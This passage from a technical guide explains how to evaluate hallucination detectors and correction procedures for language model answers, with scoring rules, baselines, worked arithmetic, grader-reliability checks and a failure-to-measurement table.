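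It also seems better for a chatbot to correct itself than for another source to correct it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot that made one false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came from the same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page. All three reduced belief in the false statement by similar amounts, 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when another source corrected it.

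Each person saw only one error, and the chatbot discussed the evidence at length. Readers who see six short corrections in one answer may lose trust much faster, which would be reasonable if the answer is full of guesses. For a single important error, these studies support using a full sentence that names the mistake, gives the replacement and updates whatever depends on it: "I wrote that Lindqvist was born in 1912, but the university's records give 1921, so she entered the university in 1939 and was twenty-eight when her flora appeared."

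## Testing whether the procedure makes answers better

A system can have an accurate detector and still make answers worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an AI agent, a system that works through a task in steps, would fail. Its AUC was 0.94. They then used it to interrupt three agents that were answering questions requiring several facts, either by undoing the latest step or by adding a warning. None of the agents improved, and one agent's success rate fell from 64% to at best 38.5%. Interrupting that agent ruined many more attempts than it rescued. A useful test therefore has to compare the finished answers with and without the procedure, as well as measure the detector's accuracy.

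### A test protocol

A fair test has five steps:

1. Write down the payoffs for plain, hedged, omitted and retracted claims before looking at any results.
2. Divide the prompts into three groups, to train the detector, tune the thresholds and run the final test. Keep all prompts about the same subject in one group.
3. Run each version of the system from the first token to the last on every test prompt.
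4. Grade the answers without telling the grader which version wrote them or what the system did along the way.
5. Report the score, precision, true claims kept, detection delay, false alarms per answer and computing cost together.

Each intervention changes the text that follows, which can help or hurt the answer. Skipping the third step and deleting flagged claims from finished answers would take less work, but it would miss these changes. In Prasad and colleagues' system, more than half of the reduction in hallucinations came from the effect of earlier corrections on later text. Vasudev and colleagues' agents show how badly a model can react to an intervention.

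The fourth step matters because graders respond to more than the answer. In *MARO* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, the grader scored identical answers differently when it saw a different record of the work behind them.

Accuracy alone can also be misleading, because it can rise while a model gives fewer right answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested five ways of training models to be more accurate. For one model, accuracy on 500 SimpleQA questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as its developers had reported, but this counted only the questions the model answered. The share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

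"True claims kept" can't be counted by matching claims one for one, because each version writes its own text. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of all relevant, correct facts that the answer states. Without a reference list, a developer can count distinct, relevant true claims and compare the total with the untouched model's. The count has to exclude irrelevant claims, even if they are true. One model in the Amatya tests, asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, wrote about the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84 for factuality. Roughly two in five of the longer biographies contained some true but irrelevant claims. Repetition can also inflate precision, as *Core* (2024) suggests, so a repeated claim should count once.

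### Three baselines and a worked example

The system should beat three simpler alternatives. Comparing it with the unmodified model shows whether intervening helps at all. Comparing it with the unmodified model's answer, cut to the same length as the system's, shows whether the system improves answers beyond shortening them. The third alternative makes the same number and kind of interventions at random places. A model may become more cautious after any correction, so this comparison separates the detector's contribution from the effect of interrupting.

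Truncation would have exposed one misleading result in the Amatya tests. One model had the highest precision on biographies, 37% compared with 35% for the untrained model, but it wrote only one short sentence per person, with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

Suppose the untouched answer has 20 true claims and 10 false ones, and its first half contains 12 of the true claims and 3 of the false ones. A detector has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, close to the best probe that Obeso and colleagues trained. It omits 7 false claims and 2 true ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the omissions don't change the later text. A true claim earns 1 and a false one loses 4:

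| Version | True | False | Precision | True claims kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 20 | 10 | 67% | 100% | −20 |
| Nine claims omitted at random | 14 | 7 | 67% | 70% | −14 |
| Truncated to 15 claims | 12 | 3 | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| Nine claims omitted by the detector | 18 | 3 | 86% | 90% | 6 |

Omitting nine claims at random gains 6 points on average, because the average claim in this answer lowers the score by two-thirds of a point. The detector gains 26 points, so 6 of those come from omitting nine claims and 20 from choosing which nine to omit.

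The truncated answer has only 15 claims, while the detector's answer has 21. If true and false claims are evenly mixed in the second half, truncating to 21 claims would leave about 15 true and 6 false claims, for a score of about −8. A developer should report truncation both at the length of the detector's answer and at whichever length scored best on the tuning prompts. Otherwise the detector may score higher only because the other answer was truncated at a bad point.

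The ranking also depends on the penalty. If each false claim subtracted 1 point instead of 4, the untouched answer would score 10, the 15-claim truncation 9 and the detector 15, so truncation would do slight harm. A developer who picks the penalty after seeing the results can make truncation look good or bad.

Claims in the same answer are related, so thirty claims from one biography are weaker evidence than thirty from different biographies, and it is better to compare versions prompt by prompt. Amatya and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by randomly redrawing the set of prompts 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference each time. On about 490 biographies, most differences in precision between the trained models and the original were too small to distinguish from chance.

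### More accurate models need better detectors

With *F* false claims and *T* true ones, omitting what this detector flags changes the score by

$$4(0.7F)-0.1T=2.8F-0.1T$$

This is positive only if there is more than one false claim for every 28 true ones. At exactly that ratio, the detector flags 2.8 true claims for every 0.7 false ones, so a flagged claim has an 80% chance of being true. That is also the probability at which asserting and omitting a claim have equal payoffs. For a detector with recall *R* and false positive rate *f*, and a penalty of *L*, the general condition is

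$$\frac{F}{T}>\frac{f}{RL}$$

In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o's biographies had one false claim for every 10 to 17 true ones, so the detector would improve them. Its descriptions of other topics had one false claim for every 31 to 52 true ones, so the same detector would make them worse. To improve the most accurate of these descriptions, the detector would need a false positive rate below 5.4% at the same recall.

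A published hallucination rate may need converting before it goes into the formula. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from four leading companies had rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing documents. If 6.5% of claims were false, there would be one false claim per 14 true ones, and the detector would help. If instead each summary made 20 claims and 6.5% of summaries contained one false claim, there would be one false claim per 307 true ones, and the detector would do harm.

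Amit and colleagues found that models were more accurate when they reasoned before answering, but their token probabilities became worse at separating right items from wrong ones. A detector that relies on those probabilities could therefore get worse as the model becomes more accurate, which is when the detector needs to improve.

Vasudev and colleagues use a similar rule for whole tasks. If a share *p* of tasks fail without intervention, interventions rescue a share *r* of the failures, and they ruin a share *d* of the successes, then intervening helps when

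$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

Here *r* and *d* include the agent's reaction to being interrupted, which a detector's recall and false positive rate do not. In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* was about 56%. With those values, interrupting would help only if more than 82% of tasks failed, and about 89% did. In the full test of 202 tasks, the success rate rose by up to 2.8 percentage points, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

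A pilot of this size takes little effort and can show whether a system is likely to do serious harm, but its estimates are rough. With a success rate of 11%, 50 tasks include only five or six successes from which to estimate *d*. Long, accurate answers also contain few false claims. If each of 50 answers had 28 true claims and one false claim, the pilot could measure a recall of 70% only to within about 13 percentage points.

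### Scoring hedged and retracted claims

The grader should first remove the hedge and decide whether the remaining claim is true. The software can then apply the payoff for a hedged claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) instead uses a rubric that treats words such as "likely" as part of the claim, so a hedged claim needs less evidence to pass. That suits judging whether a research summary is fair, but here it would let a system avoid being marked wrong by adding "probably" to everything.

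Scoring also needs a separate category for hedges. When the documents in the MARO test didn't contain the answer, one system usually said that the evidence was missing but still gave a nearby figure. A figure for the wrong year can mislead a reader even with that warning. If responses can only be scored as answers or abstentions, these hedged ones will be misclassified either way.

Under the biography payoffs for hedges (0.5 if the claim is true, −1 if it is false), hedging all 30 claims in the example would score 0, which is 20 points better than leaving them alone. Hedging only the nine flagged claims would also score 0, so using the detector would be no better than hedging every claim. Any system that hedges should therefore have to beat a version of itself that hedges everything.

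Hedging every claim lowers the score of a good answer, for example from 24 to 13 when 28 claims are true and one is false. The test set therefore needs many questions that the model answers well, and the results should include a measure like UNCLE's of how many true claims the system still states plainly.

Retractions are easy to score wrongly. Given "She was born in 1912. Actually, that year is wrong", an automatic grader might count 1912 as a false claim, ignore it because the model withdrew it, or count "1912 is wrong" as an additional true claim. The scoring rules should give the retracted claim the score set for retractions, score any replacement as a new claim, and give no separate credit for admitting the error.

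Ignoring retracted claims in the scoring would reward a system for showing claims to the reader before checking them. A system that stated all 30 claims and then retracted them would score 0 under that rule. It would score −20, the same as the untouched answer, under the biography payoffs of −0.5 for retracting a true claim and −1 for retracting a false one. Retracting only the nine flagged claims would score −2, which is better than leaving them in place but worse than the 6 points for omitting them before the reader saw them.

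### Counting the errors an alarm misses

Average delay can make a poor detector look fast if it includes only the hallucinations the detector catches. Suppose one detector catches nine of ten hallucinations, each after 10 tokens, and another catches two of ten, each after 3 tokens. The second has the lower average, 3 tokens compared with 10. Counting each miss as an 80-token delay raises the averages to 17 tokens for the first detector and about 65 for the second.

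For reasoning chains, Lu and colleagues penalize a missed error by the number of steps that remain, much as *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* penalizes it by the number of remaining tokens. But a system that ends its answers early has fewer tokens left after a miss, so it gets a smaller penalty. A fixed penalty for every miss is fairer when comparing versions whose answers differ in length. An alarm that comes before the error should count as a false alarm, not as a delay of zero.

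Recording how long each false claim was visible is also useful for a buffered system, because an alarm that comes eight tokens late does no harm to the reader if the system was holding back 13 tokens.

### How much to trust the grader

Software is fairly good at splitting answers into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 extracted claims and found that one misrepresented the answer and that the software had missed three others. But faithful splits of the same answer can differ. When Amatya and colleagues ran the automatic grader VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

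Deciding whether a claim is true is harder. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where both researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, its measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%. A grader that rejects true claims makes a model look less accurate than it is, which could lead a developer to deploy a detector that does more harm than good.

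The scores also depend on the evidence used to check claims. Checking the biographies against only the subject's Wikipedia article lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. Zhao and colleagues compared graders with human annotators. A grader that used only one Wikipedia page agreed with the annotators on 70% of claims, one that used web searches agreed on 84%, and the researchers' combined method agreed on 89%. At the combined method's price per answer, grading four versions of 500 answers would cost about $134.

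A developer can test a grader by giving it answers with known errors. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, start with a correct answer and corrupt it in four steps. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 4 to August 5, 1776, then to 1781, and in the last version the colonies are escaping Spanish rule. A good grader's score should fall at every step. Graders that split answers into claims and compared them with a reference tracked the growing errors better than language models that gave an overall verdict. The experiments date from 2025, so newer models may do better, but developers can repeat the test on the grader they plan to use.

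Errors that the grader and the detector share are especially misleading. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a grader's errors push the AUC toward 0.5 without favoring any one method if they are unrelated to the doubt score. If the errors are related to the score, they can make a bad detector look good. For example, some graders penalized long answers, and some doubt scores rose with length, so those scores seemed to detect errors partly because they tracked length.

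Even random grading errors can make a detector look much worse than it is. According to Amit and colleagues' formula, if half the claims are false and the grader mislabels 10% at random, a perfect detector gets an AUC of 0.90. The loss is greater when false claims are rare. If only 10% of claims are false and the grader mislabels 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, half of the claims it labels false are actually true, and a perfect detector gets an AUC of about 0.74.

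If the same judge is used to train the detector and grade the results, the detector and the grades are likely to share errors. Suppose two of the ten "false" claims in the earlier example are true but obscure, and the judge marks them false because it finds no evidence for them. A detector trained on that judge's labels learns to flag both. By the judge's labels, the score rises from −20 to 6, a gain of 26 points. But the original answer had 22 true claims and 8 false ones, so it should have scored −10, and the real gain was 16 points.

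*AtomCite* (2026) shows that such errors can reverse a ranking. A citation checker that read extracted text scored higher against automatic labels than one that looked at page images, but human annotators found the opposite. The text checker had scored higher because its false alarms coincided with mistakes in the automatic labels.

The final grader should come from a different developer than the training judge and, if possible, use different evidence. People should check a random sample of its verdicts, plus extra claims on which the grader and the detector disagree. The random sample is essential because errors that the grader and the detector share don't show up as disagreements.

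### Tests with exact answers

The DNA and matrix tasks belong to SALT, a benchmark that Amit and colleagues built. Other tasks include working out what a program will output and listing, in order, every animal that a passage mentions. The six main tasks contain more than 50,000 items. Each problem has only one correct answer, so a program can grade every item without error. Software generates the problems, so a developer can make new ones that no model has seen in training.

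SALT is good for testing alarms and stopping rules because the position of the first error is certain. It is also good for studying how a model reacts when someone plants or repairs an error. However, we can learn little from it about false memories, because multiplying two numbers wrongly is a different kind of mistake from inventing a birth year. The confidence scores that did best on SALT also tended to do best on a mathematics competition, but results on SALT agreed only weakly with those on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

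SALT's standard scoring also penalizes omission, because it compares items by position. Suppose the correct list is "fox, owl, bear, wolf" and the model leaves out "owl". "Bear" is then compared with "owl", and "wolf" with "bear", so only "fox" counts as correct. Amit and colleagues also tried matching that allows gaps, which raised precision but can hide mistakes in structure. A developer testing omission could instead have the system write "unknown" in place of a doubtful item and score that word as zero.

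A developer can use SALT to test whether the alarm and stopping rules work as intended, but SALT can't measure factual accuracy. To test whether they improve accuracy, the developer also needs biographies with human-checked grades, because fact-checkers make mistakes.

### Failures and the measurements that reveal them

| Failure | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The system only makes answers shorter | Truncation to the same length, and true claims kept |
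| Its detector chooses no better than chance | The same number of interventions at random places |
| The model is too accurate for the detector | False claims per true claim, compared with the break-even ratio |
| The developer fitted the thresholds to the test | Score on prompts about subjects not used for tuning |
| Interventions cause new errors later in the answer | Full runs, compared with the same deletions in finished answers |
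| The system hedges everything | True claims stated plainly, and a version that hedges every claim |
| It publishes first and retracts later | Payoffs for retractions, and how long false claims were visible |
| It pads answers with irrelevant or repeated facts | Number of distinct, relevant true claims |
| The alarm is fast but misses most errors | Average delay with a charge for every miss |
| The alarm interrupts good answers | False alarms per answer, and the share of error-free answers with at least one |
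| The detector has learned the grader's mistakes | A second grader with different evidence, and a random human check |
| The gain requires too much computation | Tokens and waiting time per answer, including discarded drafts |
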